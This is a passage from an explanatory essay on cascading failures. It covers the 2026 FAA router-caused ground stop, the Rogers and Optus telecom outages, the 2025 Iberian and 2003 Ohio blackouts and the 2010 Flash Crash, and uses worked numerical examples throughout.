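On 21 October an L3Harris technician tried to install a router at the FAA's radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and gave up. He returned on 13 November and again had difficulty. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the primary fibre-optic line had a fault the technician did not know about, which stopped the router from configuring itself properly. The technician "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said. This set off a flood of messages on the backup line, which was still copper, that spread across the network.

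Jalopnik added that a multicast setting, which sends one message to many recipients, was on by default, even though the site did not need it. That would explain how a single router could disrupt so much of the network. It also fits the FAA's later decision to turn off a "broadcasting function" on the other new routers.

When the El Dorado router came on, another at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, began flooding the network too, Duffy said in IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*. L3Harris had installed the Amarillo router about three weeks earlier. The FAA has not publicly explained why that router started flooding the network when it did.

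Staff at the Indianapolis centre were the first to notice the trouble, when they had difficulty talking to flight crews, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday*. The instability reached 17 of the 22 en route centres and several facilities that handle aircraft near airports. Because it at times affected both primary and backup lines, as Global News' *Faulty router installation, fibre optic flaw caused U.S. ground stop, FAA says* reported, the backups offered limited protection.

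The trouble began at around 3.30 p.m. According to IBTimes UK, the FAA ordered the ground stop at 3.54 and lifted it at 8.15, 4 hours and 21 minutes later. Reports that it lasted nearly five hours seem to count from the first signs of trouble.

The network stabilised after L3Harris manually blocked traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo, in effect partitioning the network during the accident. Losing two remote sites is less disruptive than a ground stop, and if the network had cut them off automatically within seconds, the FAA might not have needed to stop any flights.

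The timing made the disruption worse, because the same flood at three in the morning would have affected far fewer flights. According to MeriTalk, technicians usually work on remote sites by day and on major control facilities at night, and the FAA said it would reconsider this practice. The practice makes sense if a fault at a remote site stays there.

### Why 250 attempts a second were too many

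The FAA measured the flood at 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds:

1,000 ÷ 5 = 200 a second

1,000 ÷ 4 = 250 a second.

Tom's Hardware wrote that a modern network can typically handle hundreds of thousands of attempts a second, or even millions. The FAA has said its older equipment became unstable, but has not explained why that equipment could not discard the attempts. Two general features of such networks may explain why.

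Routers usually forward ordinary data with specialised circuits, but they pass connection requests to a slower general-purpose processor, which has to read each one even if it then rejects it. If this takes 5 milliseconds, the processor can handle 200 requests a second. If 250 arrive each second, the queue grows by 50 a second, or 3,000 a minute. The same processor also answers the regular messages that neighbouring routers send to check that the link still works. If its answers come too late, the neighbours treat the link as dead, drop it and try to reconnect, which adds more requests. Signals would then come and go, much as controllers described.

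The lines may also have been too slow. If each request takes up 100 bytes, 250 of them need

250 × 100 × 8 = 200,000 bits a second.

A standard time-division channel carries 64,000 bits per second, so the flood would more than fill three of them. A full copper line with 24 channels carries about 1.5 million bits per second and could have handled the flood with capacity left over. The FAA and L3Harris have not published the details needed to determine which limit mattered in November.

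In either case more capacity would have helped, which makes this a cascade by the test given earlier. A cheaper protection is to limit how fast each remote site may send requests. If El Dorado normally needs a few connections a minute, a limit of ten a second would never interfere with its work, but would have blocked at least 95 per cent of a flood of 200 a second.

### Landing 3,500 aircraft

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA stopped departures. Controllers and pilots landed them using some radio frequencies and radar feeds that remained reliable, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. The system that warns crews of nearby aircraft also kept working, because it relies on signals sent directly between aircraft. The FAA said every flight landed safely.

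The ground stop was a way of failing closed, but only for aircraft that had not left. Those already in flight still needed the damaged network until they landed. Stopping departures helped them indirectly, because controllers had fewer aircraft to handle every minute. The pilot-notice system's failure in January 2023 was less dangerous in this respect, since crews already in flight had read their notices before take-off. The FAA let critical medical, police and military flights continue and decided on incoming international flights case by case.

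Counts of the cancellations differ:

| Source of the count | Period | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, all operators | 13 November | about 12,462 |
| FAA, major airlines only | 13 November | 9,082 |
| FlightAware, a flight-tracking company | 13 November | 9,132 |
| Reuters | three days | more than 18,000 |

The FAA cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all the cancellations in its count, but did not say how many to subtract. Some flights would have been cancelled on any Friday. The three-day figure comes from Travel Noire (2026), which also put the number of passengers affected at more than 1.5 million. Airlines spent the weekend moving aircraft and crews back into place, so the stop partly caused the cancellations that came after it ended. The known harm was disruption, but the 2026 stop came closer to causing something worse than the 2023 stoppage did.

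### A disputed cause

HPE gave its account first, saying on 15 November that the Juniper device was "functioning exactly as intended" and had worked as the installer configured it. This may well be true, but if the multicast setting was on by default, the router could have worked exactly as configured and still started the flood, and the manufacturer would have chosen that default.

On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse, and said it had asked the router manufacturer for a software modification. HPE said the next day that nobody had asked it for one. Both statements could be true, because two types of router were involved and L3Harris did not name the manufacturer it meant. Cisco, which made the older routers, has not commented. WPXI (2026) noted that L3Harris also did not explain why 68 devices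 of the same model were already running without trouble.

Bedford testified on 1 December that the El Dorado router had a faulty fibre line, which may be the reason. KIOS's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reported that he called the event a "bad installation" but also said the FAA had learned of "a vulnerability in the system". The vulnerability deserves more weight, because a forced installation in Arkansas does not explain why a router in Texas added to the flood, or why the centres could not withstand it. The safety of a national network also should not depend on one technician's decision, even when, as officials said here, the technician is experienced. Bedford's findings were preliminary, and the FAA was still evaluating them.

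On 2 December Duffy asked for an independent investigation of how L3Harris manages the network and an audit of the FAA's own oversight. He told senators the FAA had to give its contractors "more stringent oversight", according to KOAA's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026). He also accused L3Harris of withholding network logs, but the company said FAA officials had been able to see them at its headquarters since 14 November. The logs matter more than any of the statements so far because they should record which router sent what, and when.

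All the parties have interests at stake. HPE and L3Harris both lost share value after the stop, and Duffy is asking Congress for about $50 billion for modernisation, including a new network that L3Harris would not own. An upgrade started the failure, though the age of the existing equipment probably made it worse. Jalopnik reported that Bedford and Duffy had both acknowledged that the network was not monitored well enough, which would be a problem with new equipment too.

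The 68 earlier successes were weaker evidence of safety than they appeared. If each installation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a flood, the chance of 68 without trouble would be

0.999⁶⁸ = 0.93, or 93 per cent.

But over 3,600 installations the same risk would lead to

3,600 × 0.001 = 3.6 floods on average.

L3Harris was turning on the new routers gradually, much like a staged rollout, but each one joined the same national network, so a single router could cause damage nationwide. Cloudflare's gradual database change in November 2025 had the same weakness.

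The FAA has suspended further installations and turned off the suspect function on more than 60 routers. That should prevent the same setting from causing a repeat, but the older equipment might still fail in a flood from another source. Bedford told the subcommittee that a router failure in November 2009 had led to safeguards for such changes, but added, "I don't think those have been effective," according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*.

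### Rogers, 2022: the repair network fails too

Rogers, a large Canadian telephone and internet company, suffered a comparable flood on 8 July 2022, when more than 12 million customers lost service. The flood consisted of routing information, the lists of reachable addresses that routers exchange. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) reviewed the failure for Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC.

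Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. While tidying the settings of its distribution routers, which connect local networks to the core, staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core. The core routers received more than they could process and crashed within minutes. They had no overload limit. Xona said one could have prevented the failure.

Rogers had rated the whole upgrade as high risk. After the first five phases went well, the company's risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating for the sixth to low, so staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory or seek approval from more senior managers. The earlier phases had not removed this filter, so their success was almost no evidence of whether removing it was safe.

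Mobile phones, home internet and many business services all used the same core, as did the management network, which engineers use to reach and repair equipment remotely. When the core failed, Rogers had to send people to the routers. Staff also relied on Rogers phones and internet to communicate, so the company sent SIM cards from rival networks to its remote sites. Engineers lacked the routers' error logs and had to work out which of several changes made that night to reverse. Finding the cause took about 14 of the outage's roughly 26 hours.

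In the American case, L3Harris evidently kept enough control of the network to block the two sites. This probably helps explain why the FAA could resume flights the same evening, although part of its network also kept working during the flood.

Emergency calls also failed. Canadian phone companies have agreed to let each other's customers use their networks for emergency calls during a major outage, but Rogers's radio masts were still on, and a phone that can detect its own company's mast may not look for another. Xona recommended testing emergency roaming in this situation.

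Rogers has since built a separate management network, installed connections from other companies at critical sites and added safeguards against a flood of routing data. In July 2026 it wrote that it had carried out all of Xona's recommendations, according to CRTC's *General Information*. Rogers also decided to give mobile and fixed services separate cores, so that one failure would not stop both.

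### Optus, 2023: a limit that cut off the network

Optus, one of Australia's largest telephone companies, did have an overload limit when its network failed on 8 November 2023. It told a Senate inquiry that a flood of routing information had arrived from an international network after a software upgrade there. About 90 of Optus's routers exceeded the manufacturer's default limit and disconnected themselves from the core network to avoid an overload. About 10 million customers lost service, and Optus had to send staff to some sites to reconnect or restart routers by hand.

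The limit worked as designed on each router, but the routers all received the same flood and had similar settings, so they disconnected from the network together. This was a common-cause failure, with the protection as the common cause. The failure also complicates Xona's advice to Rogers, because an overload limit can stop a core router from crashing, but customers are no better off if the router disconnects instead.

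A better limit would ignore the excess information and keep existing connections open, or act where the flood enters. At Optus, the second option would have meant cutting the link to the international network and keeping the 90 routers online. In the FAA's network, a limit at the remote sites could have isolated El Dorado and Amarillo. The same limit at the en route centres might have increased the danger, because a centre that disconnected itself would have lost the radio and radar signals still getting through.

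## The Iberian blackout of April 2025: protection that disconnects too much

Power plants disconnect themselves for protection, as Optus's routers did in 2023. On 28 April 2025, these disconnections helped to black out mainland Spain and Portugal. Each group of plants that disconnected raised the voltage for the rest, so more plants disconnected in quick succession. The grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first large disconnection. More than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

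ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators. Its leaders came from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout had not reached. The panel published its account of the facts in October 2025 and its analysis of the causes on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* called the event Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. It was also the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

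### Frequency, voltage and reactive power

Mains current reverses direction continually, completing 50 cycles a second in Europe. This rate is called the *frequency*, and large generators across the continent turn in step with it. If people use more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and if people use less, it rises. The frequency therefore shows whether supply matches demand across the whole grid.

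*Voltage* is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire, and it varies from place to place. Spain's main transmission lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV), and transformers reduce this in steps before the supply reaches homes. Voltage that is too high can break down insulation and destroy equipment.

*Reactive power* is energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the magnetic and electric fields in its equipment. It does no useful work, but equipment that supplies it raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Engineers measure reactive power in megavars (Mvar) to distinguish it from the power that does useful work, which they measure in megawatts (MW).

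A transmission line absorbs reactive power when it carries a lot of current and supplies it when it carries little, so voltage tends to rise when lines are lightly loaded. Operators can lower the voltage by switching on *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power, or by having power plants absorb more.

A power plant also has a protective relay, which measures the voltage and disconnects the plant if the voltage leaves a set range. Disconnecting makes sense for the owner because a destroyed transformer can take months to replace. A short delay before the relay acts keeps harmless spikes from disconnecting the plant.

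The grid needs a gap between the highest voltage it normally uses and the voltage at which plants may disconnect. Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV lines below 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV at times. Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. This left a margin of 5 kV for some plants and none for the others.

### The half hour before the collapse

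The morning was mild and sunny, and Spain was exporting up to 5,000 MW. A power plant in Andalusia that should have helped control the voltage had become unavailable the evening before. Another unit covered for it overnight, but in the morning the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, judged a replacement unnecessary for the rest of the day, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). The voltage became more variable from about 9.00 and briefly approached 435 kV after 10.30.

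At 12.03, power, voltage and frequency on the grid began to swing up and down about every 1.6 seconds. This oscillation lasted five minutes, mainly in Spain and Portugal, and the panel traced it to unstable power electronics in southern Spain. In a second, slower oscillation from 12.19 to 12.22, distant parts of the European grid swung against each other about every five seconds.

The Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure by reducing exports to France, reconnecting lines within Spain and holding the flow constant on a direct-current link between the countries. The oscillations died down, but less power was now leaving Spain and the rest was spread over more lines. Each line carried less load, so the voltage rose.

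Operators had also switched off some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12.32 about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Staff had to switch the rest on by hand and ran out of time.

### From the first losses to the collapse

At 12.32 exactly, the voltage was below 420 kV and the oscillations had stopped. Large renewable plants then reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. For example, a plant that absorbs 20 Mvar for every 100 MW absorbs 60 Mvar at 300 MW but only 40 Mvar at 200 MW. When the plants reduced their output, they therefore also absorbed less of the reactive power that would otherwise have raised the voltage.

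The table combines the panel's figures with the more precise times in Modern Power Systems.

| Time | Event | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12.32:00–12.32:57 | Small wind and solar plants disconnected or cut their output | 208 MW |
| 12.32:00–12.32:57 | Local networks drew more power from the main grid | 317 MW |
| 12.32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12.33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnected | 727 MW |
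| 12.33:17–12.33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected | 928 MW |
| 12.33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12.33:20 | The link to Morocco disconnected | |
| 12.33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected | |
| 12.33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnected and the grid collapsed | |

The losses up to 12.33:18 add up to

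208 + 317 + 355 + 727 + 928 = 2,535 MW,

which matches the panel's total of more than 2,500 MW. Some of the 317 MW may have been extra demand, but some probably came from rooftop solar panels that switched themselves off. Data from inverter manufacturers showed such panels disconnecting as the voltage rose. Most were too small for the grid operators to monitor.

A relay disconnected the Granada transformer because the voltage on its 220 kV side was too high. The voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV at the time, within even the stricter European limit. A control room could therefore see an acceptable voltage on the main grid while plants behind a transformer were about to disconnect.

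In October 2025 the panel still did not know why most of the plants in the next two groups had disconnected, and several Spanish companies had been slow to provide good data. According to the final report, many protection settings did not follow the rules or did not suit the grid's needs, and some relays acted without waiting for a spike to pass.

### How each disconnection caused the next

Red Eléctrica's *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025) put the Granada loss at 355 MW and 165 Mvar. The 165 Mvar mattered more for the voltage, because the plants had been absorbing that reactive power and nothing else took it up quickly enough.

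As an invented example of how this spreads, suppose four plants each absorb 150 Mvar, and losing one raises the voltage by 3 kV. The voltage starts at 432 kV, and the plants' relays have different limits.

| Plant | Disconnects above | Voltage before | Voltage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 431 kV | 432 kV | 435 kV |
| B | 434 kV | 435 kV | 438 kV |
| C | 437 kV | 438 kV | 441 kV |
| D | 440 kV | 441 kV | 444 kV |

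Plant D disconnects despite its high voltage limit because the other three disconnect first. If all four had the same limit as D, none would disconnect. A reactor that absorbed 150 Mvar would also stop the sequence if it switched on immediately after A disconnected, because the voltage would return to 432 kV and B would stay connected. The reactor would have to switch on automatically, since only 19 seconds separated the losses at Granada and Badajoz on 28 April.

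This was a cascade by the test given earlier, since the panel's simulations showed that more spare capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented it. The first plants to disconnect made conditions worse for the others, rather than shifting work onto them as happened in the Microsoft 365 outage.

After 12.33:18 the voltage in southern Spain rose sharply, and many more plants disconnected. Spain and Portugal then automatically cut off customers, a defence meant for a shortage of power, which shows up as falling frequency. It worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage further. It can also disconnect solar panels in the same streets when the grid is already short of power.

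The European system for classifying incidents was also poorly suited to such a fast event. In an extract from the final report reprinted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the panel noted that Spanish voltage exceeded 440 kV, 110 per cent of its nominal level, for 16 seconds. The system counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so none was recorded in Spain before the blackout.

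### The dispute over responsibility

In a June 2025 report, the Spanish government ruled out a cyberattack and named three factors: too little voltage control, the oscillations, and "apparently improper" disconnections by power plants, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*.

Red Eléctrica (2025) placed more of the responsibility on the generating companies. It argued that certain plants had not adjusted their reactive power as the rules required, and that its own reactors could not replace the fast response those plants should have provided. It also described an earlier incident near Zaragoza, in which two railway transformers disconnected although the voltage on the main grid was within range. Red Eléctrica suggested that the transformers' owner had adjusted them too slowly. It fairly called the incident a "prelude", but the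 incident was also a warning to Red Eléctrica as the grid operator.

The clearest statement of the companies' side is EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). Two of the generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid EPRI, an American research institute, for the review. EPRI said it did not intend to assign blame, but many of its observations concern the grid operator's decisions. The number of plants scheduled to control voltage that day was the lowest of 2025. Operators made more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage during the morning, and EPRI thought this could have made it harder for them to follow what was happening. It also asked why nobody had started hydroelectric plants to damp the oscillations, as operators often do elsewhere. The funding is a reason for caution, but these points concern records that others can check.

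Other critics blamed renewable energy. Euronews (2026) reported that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on it and about the planned closure of nuclear plants. One argument concerned *inertia*, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to keep turning, which slows any change in frequency. Solar panels have no spinning parts, so they provide no inertia.

The panel's findings support part of nearly every accusation:

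| Claim | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| Conventional plants failed to control the voltage | Several fell short of the requirement, but the rules did not specify a fast response and set no financial penalty |
| Plants disconnected too early | True of some plants, whose relays had limits below those in the rules |
| The grid operator lacked fast voltage control | It switched reactors by hand and had unused capacity when the voltage rose |
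| Renewable plants made the voltage less stable | They did, because the rules tied their reactive power to their output |
| The grid had too little inertia | More inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with Europe |

(Accounts of the first finding differ. pv magazine reported that several conventional plants supplied less than 75 per cent of the required reactive power at critical moments. The panel's slides refer to meeting the requirement for at least 75 per cent of the time, which is a different test.)

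The evidence therefore suggests that renewable plants contributed to the blackout mainly because of the rules they followed. The panel recommended that these plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible, and ENTSO-E described the remedies as already technically feasible. A grid with the same amount of solar power but different settings might well have avoided the blackout. Keeping more nuclear plants open could have helped if they had controlled the voltage properly, but some conventional plants did not do so that day.

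The CNMC, Spain's energy and competition regulator, decides legal responsibility, which the panel was not asked to assign. In April 2026 it opened a case against Red Eléctrica for a suspected "very serious" infringement. It opened 19 more against power plants owned by Iberdrola, Endesa, Naturgy, Repsol and Bahía de Bizkaia Electricidad for suspected "serious" ones, according to Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica por infracción "muy grave"* (2026). The CNMC stressed that these cases did not in themselves attribute the blackout to any company. It had concluded in March that the tools available on the day could have prevented the blackout.

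Libertad Digital's *Lluvia de expedientes de la CNMC por el apagón* (2026) described how politicians also remained divided, reaching opposing conclusions in a Senate inquiry. The opposition People's Party blamed the energy minister, Sara Aagesen, and Red Eléctrica's chair, Beatriz Corredor, citing recordings in which operators discussed voltage problems before the blackout. The governing Socialists called it "multifactorial". The two views are compatible, because a blackout can have many causes and the grid's managers can still have had plenty of warning.

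On 3 December 2026, El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that the regulator had calculated the first fines, for minor infringements, and was preparing to notify the companies. The most serious cases can take up to 18 months, so those opened in April 2026 may run until October 2027.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, for their pumps, fans and controls. A few, mainly hydroelectric ones, can start without power from the grid, which is called a *black start*. Engineers then connect some customers, use the supply to start other stations and gradually build separate islands of working grid. Finally, they synchronise the islands and join them.

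Spain could also draw on its neighbours. According to the encyclopedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, the first line from France was live again at 12.44, about ten minutes after the collapse, and the link to Morocco followed at 13.04. Portugal had no outside help at first. Its two black-start stations were not running until 16.11 and 17.26, and a connection from Spain reached it at 18.36. The Portuguese transmission grid was complete again at 0.22 the next morning, almost 12 hours after the collapse, and the Spanish one at about 4.00, almost 15½ hours after it.

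Each step can fail. Attempts to build islands failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other areas, which engineers had to restore from neighbouring ones. Sur in English's *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* reports that the CNMC later inspected nine hydroelectric stations and found that some stations in the plans had been unavailable. Others started but then vibrated and shut down, because the first group of customers used too little power for the generator to run steadily.

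Rooftop solar makes restoring power harder. Suppose a hydroelectric generator needs at least 15 MW of demand to run steadily, and engineers connect a district that uses 20 MW. If solar panels there switch back on and supply 8 MW, demand on the generator falls to 12 MW and it may stop. The engineers may not know why, because they have little information about the panels.

The stations had all passed their black-start tests, but the tests covered only starting up, without connecting any customers. The rest of the process had never been tested in full, and some of the plans dated from 2016 and 2017. The CNMC still judged the recovery "swift and effective", which seems fair given how much of it engineers were doing for the first time. During the blackout, some generating companies and local network operators lost voice communications. The panel recommended realistic tests every three years and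 at least 24 hours of backup power for the telephones and data links that engineers need.

### Ohio, 2003: an hour without alarms

Like the Iberian blackout, the North American blackout of 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people and cost lives, but it developed slowly at first. It hit the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which published its final report in 2004, traced its beginnings to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy did not know that its lines were failing.

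The alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room stalled without any warning shortly after 2.14 p.m., so operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. When the main server failed at 2.41, the backup took over everything it had been running, including the stalled program, and failed 13 minutes later. General Electric, which supplied the program, later found a race condition, the same kind of flaw that emptied the address record for Amazon's database service in 2025.

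Between 3.05 and 3.41, three major lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall, and disconnected. All three were carrying less than their rated load. Each loss moved more current onto the remaining lines, and smaller ones began to fail too. Other companies phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators trusted their own screens, which showed no alarms. The regional coordinator could not give a clear warning because an employee had turned off an analysis tool's automatic updates to fix a problem and had forgotten to turn them back on.

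At 4.06 another major line, between Sammis and Star, disconnected. Its relay had registered heavy current and low voltage as a short circuit, so here too protection disconnected equipment too soon. The cascade then spread to New York and Ontario and was largely over by 4.13. The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4.06 could have prevented the cascade.

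FirstEnergy's operators had an hour to act but did not know they needed to. Red Eléctrica's operators had watched an unsteady voltage all morning, but after the Granada transformer disconnected, they had less than half a minute to act. Better alarms would have helped little by then, but reactors that switched on automatically might have made a difference. In Ohio, regular test messages from the alarm program would have been a simple safeguard, because staff would have noticed when the messages stopped.

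## The Flash Crash of 2010: trading programs that react to each other

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Investigators found no broken part or programming error behind the Flash Crash. The trading programs belonged to separate firms and worked as their owners had intended. They affected each other only through prices and trading volume.

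### Futures, market makers and a selling rule

A *future* is a contract to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and trades on an exchange owned by CME Group in Chicago. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, which came to about $55,000 in May 2010. An investor who owns shares and fears that prices will fall can keep the shares and sell E-minis, because a gain on the futures would offset the loss on the shares.

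Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so *market makers* buy from one trader and soon sell to another for a small profit. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, often do much the same. Neither group wants to hold many contracts, because the price may move against them.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) measured how little these firms would hold. The 16 accounts it classed as high-frequency traders handled about a third of E-mini trading on the three days before the crash but never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. The slower market makers never held more than 1,500.

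On 6 May, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule makes sense when heavy trading means many people want to buy.

### From 2.32 to 2.45 p.m.

The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and shares. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted an edited summary. Investors were already nervous about European government debt that day. By 2.30 p.m. Eastern time, the value of waiting buy orders for E-mini futures had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

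The sale began at 2.32, and the company sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale at least as large, it had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000, using people for some orders and programs that took account of price and time for others.

High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts and built up a holding of about 3,300. Between 2.41 and 2.44 they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in all. The rise in volume led the selling program to sell faster, and the price fell by about 3 per cent in those four minutes.

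Few other buyers appeared, so the high-frequency traders began passing contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds after 2.45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. Waiting buy orders fell to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent. At 2.45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

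### How volume can grow without new buyers

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post on the official findings, described a loop in which selling raised the trading volume and the higher volume prompted the program to sell faster.

Suppose the program sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, which starts at 1,500 contracts. Investors who intend to keep their contracts will buy 100 a minute from the program. High-frequency firms buy any left over and trade each one among themselves 15 times a minute. Other trading adds 1,000 contracts a minute to the volume.

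| Minute | Program sells | Investors buy | Left with fast firms | Passed between them | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 100 | 35 | 525 | 1,660 |
| 2 | 149 | 100 | 84 | 1,260 | 2,409 |
| 3 | 217 | 100 | 201 | 3,015 | 4,232 |
| 4 | 381 | 100 | 482 | 7,230 | 8,611 |

Total volume is the other trading plus the program's sales and the contracts passed between the fast firms. It grows more than fivefold in four minutes, although investors never buy more than 100 contracts a minute. If the fast firms had kept the leftover contracts, the program's sales would have settled at about 99 a minute, which the investors could absorb. A program that sold more slowly when the price fell would also have weakened the loop.

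More buyers would have stopped the fall in prices, so this was a cascade. No single owner could see all of it, because the loop depended on both the mutual fund company's selling rule and the high-frequency firms' limits on holdings, and each company knew only its own.

### Trades at a penny and at $100,000

The fall reached the stock market through *arbitrageurs*, who profit from price differences between markets. They bought the cheap E-minis and sold the shares in the index, or funds that tracked it, which pushed their prices down too.

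A second crisis began at about 2.45, just before the E-mini recovered. Many firms that normally bought and sold shares had programs that paused automatically after a sharp price move, so that staff could check whether the data was wrong or something terrible had happened. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but many paused together and withdrew their buy orders. Some went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold, so they could cover only some of the shares.

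Sell orders kept arriving. Many came from small investors who had placed *stop-loss orders*, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. With the usual buyers gone, some of these orders were filled at *stub quotes*. Market makers posted these prices, which were far from any sensible value, to satisfy a rule that they must always quote a price. Some shares traded at a penny or less, and others at as much as $100,000.

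The damage was severe but limited to a small share of trading. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 98 per cent of the shares traded changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2.40 price, but more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were at least 60 per cent away from it. The SEC (2010) provisionally counted 326 affected securities, 227 of them exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of assets but trade like a single share. Such funds made up only about a tenth of all securities.

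That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the industry's own regulator, cancelled every trade priced at least 60 per cent away from the share's price at 2.40 p.m., so an investor who had sold at half price was held to the sale. The prospect of cancellation had also discouraged buyers during the crash, because a firm that bought a share cheaply and resold it could find that only the purchase had been cancelled, leaving it owing a share it didn't have.

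### What caused the fall

CME Group (2010) objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume. The seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of the contracts sold during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. Waddell & Reed, the Kansas company that press reports identified as the seller, had similarly said in its defence that the market normally absorbed trades of that size easily (FOW, *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*).

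A small share of volume is weak evidence of a small effect, because the loop inflates the volume. In the fourth minute of the example, the program accounts for

381 ÷ 8,611 = 4.4 per cent

of the trading, although it is the only source of unwanted contracts. A better comparison leaves out the contracts that traders merely passed along. Between 2.32 and 2.45, longer-term investors sold more than 80,000 contracts net and bought about 50,000, according to the official summary. The program sold about 35,000. Without it, sales would have been about 45,000, and there would have been enough buyers. This assumes that everyone else would have done the same, which is doubtful, since some investors probably bought only because the price had fallen.

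CME Group's stronger point is that more than half of the sale took place while prices were rising. The program sold about 2,700 contracts a minute before the pause and roughly 6,700 a minute after it, so fast selling was not enough to push the price down. The official account explains why the program sped up, but the shortage of buyers matters just as much, and the sale only partly explains that shortage.

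Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders' holdings responded to falling prices much as they had on the previous three days, while the slower market makers changed their pattern. In a 2014 version of the study, the researchers concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The same behaviour could thus make a fall worse even though it had done no visible harm the day before. The study is not independent support for the official account of the futures market, because that account drew partly on an early version of it.

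In April 2015, police in London arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house. US authorities accused him of *spoofing*, which means creating a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders the trader intends to cancel. Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest* reported the CFTC's claim that he had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year's home confinement.

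Large false sell orders could help explain why so few people were willing to buy that afternoon. But the prosecutors themselves said Sarao switched his program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall. His plea establishes that he spoofed the market, but not how much this affected the price on 6 May. Kirilenko and colleagues had no data on orders that never led to a trade, so their study cannot measure that effect. CME Group (2015) repeated that the futures market had not caused the crash and claimed that regulators agreed. That is hard to reconcile with the 2010 report, which placed the first crisis in that market.

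Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", and the evidence supports him. The large sale probably started the steep fall, but the fall might not have happened in a calmer market or if the selling program had taken account of price.

### Knight Capital: one firm's faulty program

On 1 August 2012, a fault inside one broker, Knight Capital, disrupted the prices of many shares. Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. It settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

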